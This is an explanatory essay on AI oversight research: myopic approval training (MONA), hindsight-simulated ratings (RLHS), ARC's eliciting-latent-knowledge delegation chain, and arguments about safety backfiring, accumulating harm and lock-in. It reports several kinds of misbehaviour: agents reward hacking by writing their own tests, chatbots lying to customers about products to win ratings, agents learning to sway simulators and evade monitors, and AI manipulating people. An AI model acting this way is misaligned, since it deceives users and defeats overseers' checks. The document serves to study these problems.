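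MONA also reduces performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer could not have approved it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. In most other work, an incomprehensible plan with a high score might be brilliant or might be exploiting a fault in the scoring. Using MONA means giving up both. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this sacrifice was probably unnecessary and recommended better monitoring instead.

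How much an agent loses depends on the overseer's foresight. The researchers prove that if the approval matches the value of the best possible continuation, MONA finds the best possible policy. If an expert gives the approval and correctly predicts how well they would do from each position, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. Real overseers make mistakes, and the agent has an incentive to exploit them, because making an action *look* useful raises its approval.

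Filan raised a related objection by the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer deciding whether to approve the first paragraph of a book imagines how the book will continue. If it would become propaganda that the overseer would enjoy or fail to recognise, the overseer may approve the paragraph. The agent then gets credit for a harmful long-term plan even though no later reward reaches it. A bad plan of several steps can succeed under MONA if it deceives the overseer at the first step.

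Letting the overseer see what happens next is one remedy, but it can bring back the original problem. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues had a model that was no longer learning complete the task, and based the approval on the result. The agent quickly learned to influence that model, and multi-step cheating returned. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options between foresight and results. The most cautious overseer approves only actions that would help with its own plan. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful an action will be to the agent. Further along the range, the overseer simulates the rest of the task. At the far end, it waits for the real result, which turns MONA back into ordinary training.

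Checking steps one at a time can also miss harm that results only from their combination. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* raises this concern about long sequences of individually harmless actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company now monitors the whole sequence of actions its long-running models take, because each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Developers can combine such monitoring with step-by-step rewards, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent with ordinary training may learn to evade a monitor whose verdicts affect its reward.

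### Ratings from people who do not yet know the result

The second paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), criticises judgements made too early. Many developers train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high ratings. People usually give these ratings at the end of a conversation, before they have acted on the advice, so they have to predict whether it will turn out well, partly from what the chatbot has told them. The paper argues that collecting ratings this early rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic.

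In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens as a result. The evaluator sees this outcome before rating the conversation. The chatbot can still influence what the user decides, but it should not be able to influence the simulated consequences of that decision. Even if the simulator makes mistakes, the chatbot gains nothing by describing the product falsely, as long as those mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot says.

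The main test is a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the shop offers three options. Only the chatbot can see a table of their features. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,500 and $1,850, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.81.

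Now suppose that none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. If it falsely claims that one of them does, the customer happily buys that television and gets a utility of −1. An immediate rating may well favour the lie, but a rating given after the customer learns the television's real resolution will favour the honest answer.

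Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of shop or service. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers, evaluators and outcomes. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, a smaller model they trained as the shop's chatbot. They used two common training methods: PPO, in which the chatbot produces new answers during training, and DPO, in which it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

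| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, ratings after simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, ratings after simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, since no other choice, including buying nothing, scores below zero. When the small model itself served as the simulator, the simulated outcomes were less accurate, but utility under PPO still rose to 0.12. In simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice, training on immediate ratings also increased satisfaction while reducing true utility.

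Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people, 100 per version. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

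| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a manager who measured customer satisfaction at the end of each conversation could not have told the honest chatbot from the misleading one. The second ratings differ by more than a point.

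The study used real people, but their purchases were part of an experiment with only ten shopping scenarios. Language models gave the ratings used in training. The shop also suits hindsight particularly well, because a single fact decides whether a purchase was a mistake and the customer learns it immediately. Liang and colleagues say that processes with many stages and complicated causes would need more elaborate simulations.

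They also prove that hindsight becomes more accurate as it covers a longer period. Suppose an evaluator sees what happens for N periods after the advice. The difference in utility between two policies, as calculated from those periods, is then wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, this limit is about 3.1 after ten periods and 0.05 after fifty. It is much less reassuring about catastrophes. If a single period can bring a loss of 1,000, the limit after fifty periods is about 46, and it is that low only because discounting reduces the weight of later harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 but γ is 0.999, the limit is still about 950 after fifty periods, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing certain about the total.

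### When to wait for the results

The two papers agree more than their recommendations suggest. In both experiments, the agent learned to corrupt the evidence used to judge its work. In the programming task, that evidence was the results of tests the agent had written. In the shop, it was the customer's expectation, which came from the chatbot. Each remedy relies on evidence that the agent has less control over.

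Swapping the remedies shows the difference. If the shop's customers approved each answer as soon as they received it, MONA would reward the same false claims as RLHF, because a lie about a television is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and list flattery and similar behaviour among the problems MONA cannot solve. But an overseer who could see the table of features would reject the lie without waiting for anyone to buy the television. In the programming task, hindsight based on the agent's own tests failed, but hindsight based on the experience of people who later used the program would have exposed the cheating.

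Waiting for results therefore helps when the harm appears before the judgement and the agent cannot disguise it. Foresight is necessary when the harm appears later, or when the agent can influence the results or the person who interprets them. If a television's screen fails after three years, a rating given after one month will favour the chatbot that recommended it. Someone rating CFCs in 1950, after twenty years of experience, would have rated them highly because nobody yet knew that they damaged the ozone layer. Hindsight also cannot protect against an irreversible catastrophe, because nobody can correct the agent afterwards.

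Foresight works only if the overseer knows enough to predict the harm without relying on the agent's account. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the work of Liang and colleagues and conclude that, for future systems more capable than people, it will be safer to use foresight and deal with single-step deception by other means, such as giving overseers better tools. Neither experiment tests this conclusion. One used two-step tasks and a small grid, the other used short conversations about shopping, and all of the models were far weaker than those future systems would be.

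The simulated outcomes in RLHS are a model's forecasts presented as results, so they are not hindsight in the full sense. They protect the evaluator from the chatbot's optimism, but the evaluator still cannot learn of any harm that the simulator fails to predict.

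## Asking whether people are safe one day from now

An overseer who approves an AI's actions in advance has to foresee their results, which may be impossible if those results unfold over decades. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a much easier alternative, in which a person would judge only what happens to them over the next 24 hours and pick the future self they most trust to decide what comes next. That self would do the same for the following day, and so on along a very long chain. Only people far along the chain, who would have had time to learn much more, would judge the far future.

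The idea appears in the appendices of a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano and his co-authors offer it as an illustration and do not claim that it is precise or even desirable. They try to handle delayed harm through a series of short-term checks, and most of the difficulties come from harm that takes longer than a day to show.

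### What the AI would have to answer honestly

People cannot observe everything that happens to them, so they would rely on the AI's answers. The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People choose between its plans by looking at the camera footage it predicts for each. If a plan ends with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage looks as good as if the diamond were safe. The AI predicted the footage correctly, so it must in some sense know about the picture. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) means training the AI to report such facts.

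Training the AI on easy cases, where people already know the answer, does not guarantee that it will report what it knows. It could instead learn to report what a person watching the footage would believe. Both habits give correct answers in every easy case and differ only when the footage would fool people. Christiano and colleagues did not find a training method that works in the worst case, so the proposal depends on somebody eventually finding one.

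They also limit the goal to *narrow* questions, which people already understand and which have a clear answer for anyone who knows the facts. Many of these questions concern the past. Healthy-looking people on camera may be the same people who were there yesterday, living as usual, or they may be recordings, actors or machines. A substitute looks normal only because somebody has worked to make it look that way, so asking how a scene came about reveals more than a snapshot would. But if the true explanation involves something people have no concept of, the AI may attribute the scene to chance.

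### From one day to the far future

Even an honest AI could not usefully answer the question "How good are the consequences of this plan?" Deciding whether an alien form of life has moral value, for example, might require ideas that nobody has developed yet. People can much more easily say whether they would rather be someone who ate dinner or someone who missed it.

Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock a door. It predicts the user's condition a day later with the door locked and with it unlocked, and the user asks questions about both outcomes. If the user would miss a meal with the door unlocked, they will probably prefer to be the version behind the locked door. In the full procedure, the user compares all the people they could delegate to, in every future the AI is considering, and picks the one whose decisions they trust most. This will usually be a version of themselves, because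 a person changes little in one day. They could pick someone else, for instance if they were about to die or thought another person was wiser.

If H₀ is the user today, the chain continues by the rule

Hₙ₊₁ = the person whom Hₙ most trusts to decide next

When the chain has many steps, the AI takes whichever action today leads to the result that the last person in the chain likes best. Nobody has to wait for the chain to finish, because the AI predicts today what every later person would ask and choose. In practice the future is uncertain, so each person would have to choose between sets of possible successors with different probabilities. Christiano and colleagues leave open how to combine those successors' opinions, though they expect the question to have an answer.

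The chain can catch slow harm that checking only the next day would miss, because today's action depends on what people at the end of the chain would think of its results. If their judgement is still sound, they can also judge those results better than anyone alive today.

### What the proposal takes for granted

Christiano and colleagues make four assumptions. The first is that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy without much difficulty while it carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open. The second is that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for later generations to work out what is good, and meanwhile provide the basics according to present moral views. The third is that the AI's reasoning about what people want and will say is at least as good as the report's. The fourth is that the people in the chain are sensible and can follow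 reasoning of that difficulty.

The assumption about safety matters most if the AI has rivals. If protecting people took a lot of resources, an AI that neglected them could gain power faster. The authors think the protective AI could keep up by using the same methods as its rivals, without knowing in detail what people in the distant future will want. It would only have to understand that they will be unhappy if they have lost control of their world.

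A long chain also gives small errors many chances to occur. If each day's choice had a one-in-1,000 chance of going irreparably wrong, the chain would have about a 69 per cent chance of lasting a year and less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting ten. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, the daily risk would have to be below about one in 35,000.

Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's everyday choices already affect who they will be tomorrow. The comparison is fair for those choices, but the AI also searches through many possible futures, and the person who looks most trustworthy among thousands may be unusually likely to choose badly. Christiano and colleagues recognise this danger in a footnote and suggest that delegating to a range of people may sometimes be better than delegating to a single favourite.

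The chain might also start from bad values. In a discussion titled *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a reader pointed out that some people truly want to hurt others and would resist attempts to change them. Christiano answered that he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, while keeping options open. He does not think AI should replace that process. His answer does not resolve the objection, because people with time and safety may still reach cruel conclusions.

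### Harm that a good day can hide

After 24 hours, a person can tell that they have eaten and that nobody has shot them, but they may not be able to tell that someone they talked to that day cleverly manipulated them into a position they would otherwise reject. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a virus that gradually but completely changes a person's values, with few noticeable effects in the short term. In both cases the person looks well after a day, chooses a successor in good faith, and passes the damage along the chain.

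Honest answers to narrow questions would not reveal either problem. If the people on camera were really dead, the AI would have to say so. But it may describe anything people cannot understand as chance, so it would describe a plan that influences someone's thinking in ways nobody understands just as it describes random noise. A more ambitious version of ELK might warn people about influences they would disapprove of, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that their methods could do this.

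They propose to avoid manipulation without having to detect it. They assume that subtle manipulation is rare unless somebody selects actions very carefully to cause it. A person who considers many futures that look equally good today should therefore find that few of them lead to the manipulator's preferred conclusion.

### A thousand advertisements

The report uses the example of a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. They can review their reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

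Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements, and only number 617 has this effect. The viewer will be equally well the next day whichever one they see, so beforehand they have no preference between them. The AI considers a plan to switch most of the world's factories to making paperclips in five years' time. It predicts how the viewer would rate the plan, from −10 to 10, after seeing each advertisement. The predicted rating is 10 after number 617 and −10 after any of the other 999. The marketer has made it 99 per cent likely that the viewer will see number 617.

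| Whose opinion counts | Score for the plan |
|---|---|
| The viewer of number 617 alone | 10 |
| All viewers, weighted by how likely each advertisement is | 9.8 |
| All viewers equally | −9.98 |

With equal weights, the AI rejects the plan, even though neither it nor the viewer knows how the advertisement works or even that it is manipulative. Weighting by probability does not help, because the marketer controls the probabilities. The AI therefore has to predict what people would think after seeing advertisements they will almost certainly never see. Christiano and colleagues say that answering such questions may remain an open problem even if somebody solves narrow ELK. It is harder still when the AI has to imagine the other options a rival considered, and the AI could not defend anyone against a rival it did not suspect existed.

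Averaging also requires a limit on the scores. If the viewer of number 617 could rate the plan at one million, the average would be about 990 and the AI would go ahead. A majority vote would avoid this, because the viewers reject the plan by 999 to 1.

A more serious weakness is that good influences can be rare too. Imagine that in 1974 one of 1,000 magazines contained an article on Molina and Rowland's work, and that its reader became the only one to want a ban on CFCs. This reader would be outvoted in the comparison, just as the paperclip enthusiast is. People could avoid this by saying in advance that they want scientific evidence to influence them, because the futures in which they read the article would then look better than the others. Christiano has since described a similar approach, in which people approve the influences they want instead of trying to recognise manipulation. He admits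 that this may be hard, because views develop partly through competition between people, and welcome persuasion can be difficult to separate from unwelcome persuasion.

### When most futures impair judgement

The report itself gives a counterexample to averaging. People have adapted to an atmosphere with a certain composition and pressure. Suppose slightly different air causes no obvious problem at first but impairs their judgement so slowly that no outside observer could tell anything had gone wrong.

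Suppose the AI considers 1,000 gas mixtures, one of which is ordinary air. People feel well after a day in any of them, but the 999 mixtures other than air impair judgement over the following years. If people with impaired judgement come to rate a disastrous plan at 10, while people who breathe ordinary air rate it at −10, the equal-weight average is 9.98, and the AI adopts the plan.

The calculation is the same as for the advertisements, with the signs reversed. The person in the one unusual future may be the only one whose judgement has gone wrong or the only one whose judgement is still sound, and the AI cannot tell which from the ratings alone. The virus could create either situation. If somebody released it deliberately and most of the futures being compared do not contain it, averaging works. If it spreads through nearly all of them, infected people's ratings dominate the average.

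Christiano and colleagues reply that the average should be only a presumption, which the AI can set aside for a good reason, such as one situation being the most similar to the conditions in which people have historically lived. Ordinary air would then count for more than the 999 alternatives, even if the AI did not know how the others cause harm. They do not give the same extra weight to whatever would happen by default, because a manipulator may already have arranged it.

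When an AI cannot tell which changes matter, it could act cautiously, for instance by shielding people from some of them or by agreeing with other AIs to change things slowly. Christiano and colleagues expect fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, because the air, unlike the marketer, is not an adversary. They see the problem more as a general risk of rapid technological change than as a problem of AI alignment.

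This reply uses the past as evidence of which conditions preserve good judgement, just as physicists use cosmic rays as evidence about collisions. Its weak point is the idea of similarity, because people need some idea of which differences could matter before they can choose the right measure. Air with a trace of CFCs was almost identical to the air of a century earlier, yet the difference mattered greatly for the ozone layer.

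### Learning too late that something went wrong

The researcher Wei Dai, in questions to Christiano, compared the proposal with a version from 2012. The earlier version defined good outcomes by an extremely long calculation about hypothetical people, and Dai had objected at the time that a powerful AI might be unable to reason about that calculation. Christiano replied that the new version relies on easier predictions, about people living in the real world under their AI's protection.

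Dai then asked how the AI could find out what the last person in the chain thinks it should do today, since that person would be busy with their own life. The AI could imagine a copy of them in a simulated room and explain today's situation to it, but the copy would know that it was not in the real world. Christiano would prefer each person simply to say what they want to happen next, as if instructing their own AI. He explained that this is not enough, because by the time those people speak, the AI may already be in a bad position that it cannot repair.

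Suppose an AI looks after a town for ten years under one of two plans. Under both, everyone is well fed and safe each day, so about 3,650 daily checks in a row find nothing wrong. Under only one plan does the AI also build up money, allies and defences. In the tenth year a hostile AI threatens the town, and the residents ask their AI for protection. If it has not made those preparations, it can do nothing. It had become too late to save the town at some earlier date, which nobody noticed because the residents did not know their AI had failed to prepare.

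Christiano answers that the AI should discover this in its predictions, before it commits to either plan. When it foresees a request it cannot meet, it considers a different plan. The residents in the predicted future only have to ask for what they want, and do not have to understand their position or work out when it went wrong. This works only if the prediction extends to the tenth year and includes the threat. If the simulator cannot compute an event, no forecast can test how a state would respond to it, so a danger that only such an event would trigger can stay hidden however far ahead the AI looks.

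Christiano doubts that the strict form of this idea can work. People in a predicted future may become wiser and realise that something in their past was bad. If they say so, the AI will choose another future, and they will never exist. Someone who understood this might claim to be content. The AI would then lose the information that should have made it choose another future, along with its incentive to prepare properly.

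Dai also worried that the chain might lead to people in improbable futures that the AI could not predict well. Christiano replied that he wants to delegate only to people who closely resemble those who will really exist, partly because very unfamiliar people would be hard to predict and might behave strangely.

### Why later approval is not enough

Jonathan Uesato, another AI researcher, has argued that such a system has to judge actions in foresight, even if somebody solves narrow ELK. If a developer carries out an AI's plan, waits, asks people how they like the result, and trains the AI on their answers, the training rewards the AI for creating people who give high ratings. The AI may truthfully report that the cameras work and that the people on screen are alive, healthy and sincere, but this is also true of the paperclip enthusiast, who would give the plan full marks. Waiting for results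 helped in the RLHS shop because a customer's opinion of a television cannot change its resolution, but here the opinions used to judge the plan are themselves a result of it.

The same plan fails when people judge it in advance, because someone who has not seen the advertisement looks at the predicted future, sees a person devoted to paperclips, and rejects it. The AI can still learn from experience what its actions lead to, as long as people decide whether they want those results before it acts.

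Uesato adds that a procedure can appear to use foresight but still rely on hindsight. Evaluators can easily reject a world obsessed with paperclips, but a real future may contain strange technologies, new ideologies and societies organised in unfamiliar ways. Present-day evaluators may not understand such a future and may be tempted to choose the one whose inhabitants seem happiest, which would mean relying on the opinions of people whom the AI may have manipulated. The same problem arises if evaluators see only a predicted written report from the future instead of predicted camera footage.

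As a safeguard, the appendices have people in one possible future judge a different one, so an AI cannot improve a future's score by making that future's inhabitants easy to please. Researchers call this *decoupled* feedback. The evaluators may still judge poorly, because they may have different preferences from the people living in the future they judge, and they may understand an unfamiliar world no better than we would.

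Christiano agreed that people in 2022 could not judge a realistic distant future. ARC's staff used the name "flourishing-prime" for bad outcomes that are very hard to tell from human flourishing. Uesato expected people to need much better ways of judging complex futures in advance, perhaps by listening to AI systems debate them, but Christiano thought the judgements would resemble ordinary decisions about tomorrow. Someone in 2028 would judge 2029 and someone in 2029 would judge 2030, so people in 2022 would not have to judge 2030 themselves. Christiano called the process a bit scary, but no worse than people choosing their own course from year to year.

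His answer is convincing if life changes slowly enough for each person to understand the next one's situation. It depends on the AI's ability to protect people from rivals so that they can take their time. If competition forces people to accept changes they don't understand, even one step in the chain could require the kind of judgement Uesato had in mind.

### What ARC has done since

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress on ELK or understand clearly why it is hard. Christiano thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution was possible. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes most of the approaches in the original report as alternatives that the group no longer pursues. The group had turned to explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour, partly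 to estimate how likely they are to do something catastrophic that nobody has yet observed.

Christiano returned as executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026 to lead this work. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI broadly surpasses people and makes the researchers' work obsolete. ARC's website still refers readers to the 2021 report for its wider agenda.

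The delegation proposal has since received little attention. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a member of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), speaking only for himself, still favours a local version in which AI keeps the user safe, helps them learn, and leaves hard questions to their future self. He regards decoupled feedback as a real technical problem, and thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align an AI to. He writes that the group has spent very little time on this question recently and that it will be years before it can test its techniques for this purpose.

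## Early help and early choices that raise later stakes

ARC's proposal assumes that keeping people safe today leaves them better placed tomorrow. "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, *Philosophical Studies*, 2025) describes cases where protection leaves people worse placed, because it postpones a failure until the failure can do more damage. The paper applies this idea to efforts to make AI safe.

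### The doomed rock climber

A rock climber four feet above the ground asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The onlooker is certain that she will fall before she reaches the top, with or without chalk. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With chalk she will get higher first, and the fall may kill her, so the onlooker should refuse.

Someone who checked on the climber a few minutes later could easily conclude that refusing was a mistake, because with chalk she would be unhurt and halfway up the cliff instead of on the ground with a broken ankle. A snapshot evaluation that counts injuries favours chalk until she falls, while look-ahead evaluation favours refusing.

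The argument about AI has the same structure, with four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, as chalk raises the expected height of the fall.
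4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Together these premises imply that nobody should provide safety measures for AI. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion few people can accept. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise is false.

Cappelen and colleagues do not extend the argument to every kind of safety. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous later, and locking a door does not make burglars more powerful. The third premise therefore needs a link between safety and power. One possible link is that AI that seems safe attracts more funding, so developers build powerful systems sooner. Cappelen and colleagues do not measure how strong this effect is. As with CFCs, we also cannot learn how often help backfires from a case chosen because it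 ends badly.

### Ways to resist the conclusion

An optimist can argue that failure is not certain because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters rarer is not enough, because a rarer disaster tends to come later, when AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and preventing all harm takes much more precise control than causing it. Even if AI improves safety as fast as it increases danger, the balance will fluctuate, and one brief lapse could be disastrous.

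Whether failure is certain depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 37 per cent, and failure is certain eventually. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance of ever failing stays below 2 per cent. Human error makes such a steady decline hard to sustain, so Cappelen and colleagues have good reason to expect a failure at some point if development continues indefinitely, but much less reason to treat it as certain within any particular period.

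Another reply is that the size of the first failure is the wrong thing to minimise. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues accept that saving the village is right in this case, but answer that an AI catastrophe is not certain in the way these attacks are, and that an early disaster might prompt people to prevent a later one. Letting the village be destroyed would save lives on average only if it raised the town's chance of being saved by more than one in fifteen.

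People may also learn from a serious first failure how to prevent the next. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This misses the objection, which is that the first fall may change what happens on later climbs. Their stronger reply is that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI.

It may also be possible to limit the damage a failure does. Cappelen and colleagues call this mitigation, and think it faces the same obstacles as prevention, since undoing harm is usually harder than avoiding it and nobody can bring back the dead. They add that mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If failure is instead equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same but the average damage is 125 units.

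### How much help is enough

Suppose a low fall is a loss of 1, a high fall is a loss of 100, and nothing else matters. Without chalk, the climber is certain to have a low fall, so she loses 1. With chalk, she finishes with probability q and otherwise falls from high up, so her expected loss is 100(1 − q). This is less than 1 only if q is above 99 per cent. Even chalk that raised her chance of finishing from zero to 95 per cent would increase her expected loss from 1 to 5.

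The result changes if reaching the top has a value, v, or if the help also reduces the cost of a high fall, h. Help is then worthwhile when

q > (h − 1)/(h + v)

| Value of finishing | Cost of a high fall with help | Help is worthwhile if the chance of finishing is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | above 99% |
| 100 | 100 | above 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | above 9% |
| 0 | 10 | above 90% |
| 0 | 2 | above 50% |
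| 0 | 0.5 | anything, even zero |

For AI, the value of finishing, v, would include cures for diseases and other benefits of advanced systems. Cappelen and colleagues object that every such benefit has a competing harm, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. This is a reason to be unsure of v, but not to set it to zero.

They make a larger concession for help that softens the fall. If the onlooker fixed handles to the rock, the climber would get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. Climbing with handles could be a great idea even if she were still certain to fall. The argument may therefore not apply to an AI safety measure that both prevents failures and limits their damage.

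Extra height also stops mattering once a fall from the present height would be fatal. If a fall from either height does 100 units of harm, any increase in the chance of finishing makes chalk worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this for the climber, but they doubt that the damage AI could do has an upper limit, because AI might do worse than kill everyone.

So far the onlooker has had only two options, but the climber might also be able to come down from four feet and lose nothing. If only falls count, coming down is better than a low fall, and better than chalk unless chalk makes success certain. If finishing is worth 100, chalk is better than coming down only when her chance of finishing is above 50 per cent. Chalk could also get her to a ledge from which she could still climb down. If only falls count and she would otherwise fall from four feet, chalk is then better only if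 she would finish or get down safely more than 99 per cent of the time.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *AI Safety* overlooks the option of stopping, although a pause in development is the main safety measure that some campaigners want. The paper's third premise does not apply to a pause, which limits the power of AI instead of helping it grow. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. The argument is most convincing against safety work that mainly lets developers continue, and it gives some support to measures that make them stop.

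### Small harms that accumulate

The climber is better off with a small early fall because it ends the climb, but a society continues after a small failure and may be weaker when the next one comes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers.

A *decisive* catastrophe results from one abrupt event. In the standard example, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources, and people cannot stop it. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger it would once have survived causes it to collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually add up to a significant total.

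She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. False videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust in public information. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and people cannot coordinate a recovery because they no longer believe official information. Governments struggle with their own crises, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

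Kasirzadeh's argument depends on the connections between these problems. A disturbance in one part of society spreads to others, and the effects reinforce each other. As damage accumulates, society loses some of its ability to correct itself, until a disturbance it would once have absorbed pushes it past a threshold.

Reviewers could approve every step and still leave a society too weak to survive a shock. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and collapses if a shock exceeds what it has left. Reviewers approve any new use of AI that removes fewer than 10 points, and each one removes 2. After 38 approvals, 24 points remain, so a shock of 25 causes collapse, although it would have left the original society with 75. If each harm also makes the next 5 per cent larger, 22 approvals are enough, and the last removes less than 6 points. But if each harm stays at 2 points and the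 society recovers 2 points after each approval, it doesn't weaken over time.

The reviewers go wrong because they measure each new harm but not the remaining resilience. Anyone who could measure that resilience would see the danger without a list of past approvals. Kasirzadeh similarly recommends a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do to detect risks to the whole banking system. She also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI. She argues that separate frameworks for social and catastrophic risks now leave gaps in which harm can build up unnoticed.

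One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weak evidence that recovery would be impossible, since most of the disrupted economies recovered. The trigger in her scenario, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, would also be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it's hard to tell how much of the collapse is due to the earlier damage.

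Critics may also say the hypothesis is too complex to be useful. She answers that this complexity is realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. But she has not yet tested the hypothesis, and no one yet knows how to identify the warning signs of an approaching threshold. Evidence that societies repair such damage faster than it accumulates would count against her view. So would evidence that harms in one sector rarely worsen those in another, or that societies with many AI-related problems recover from shocks as well as others do.

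If she is right, the climber is a misleading model for small AI failures, because preventing them would preserve the resilience society needs to withstand a larger one. But preventing small failures could do harm if they would have alarmed people into making repairs, as an early fall might persuade the climber to give up.

### The case for lock-in

A collapse matters for a very long time only if nobody recovers from it, and less dramatic choices also raise the question of whether their effects last. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, argues that decisions made this century could shape civilisation for as long as it exists. For this to happen, the decisions must be ones that could easily have gone differently, and their effects must last for a meaningful share of civilisation's future and change how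 good we should expect that future to be.

*Lock-in* happens when a wide-open question about the long-term future becomes largely settled. A locked-in society can still change, but the range of futures it might reach has become much narrower.

In the past, rulers died, their successors disagreed with them, and new technology or foreign rivals upset their plans. MacAskill expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, to remove many of these obstacles. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and store copies of the AGI in many places. If later versions began to drift, the government could reload the original and compare them with it. Values could also persist if rulers lived indefinitely, if parents or companies chose the values of the beings they create, or if people altered their own minds so that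 they could never change a belief.

Shares of resources might also last. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that star systems may be easy to defend, since attackers would have to cross enormous distances and defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If so, whoever first settled a star system could keep it indefinitely.

Rulers could gain permanent control even if they cannot secure it at the start. MacAskill imagines rulers who can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. At this rate, 27 terms cover more than a billion years. If the rulers have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each term, their chance of surviving all 27 is nearly 6 per cent. If every term lasted only 10 years, their chance of surviving even 1,000 years would be about 3 in 100,000. The argument depends on rulers continuing to find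 ways to double the length of their terms, which nobody has yet done for long.

MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be. He attributes most of this to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. These are personal judgements that depend on AGI arriving soon and speeding up technological progress enormously.

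### The case for washing out

The opposing view is that the effects of our choices *wash out*, either because they fade or because nobody can predict whether they will do good or harm. Schwitzgebel (2023) defends a strong version in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, arguing that nobody can justifiably believe that any action available now will have a significant good effect more than a billion years from now.

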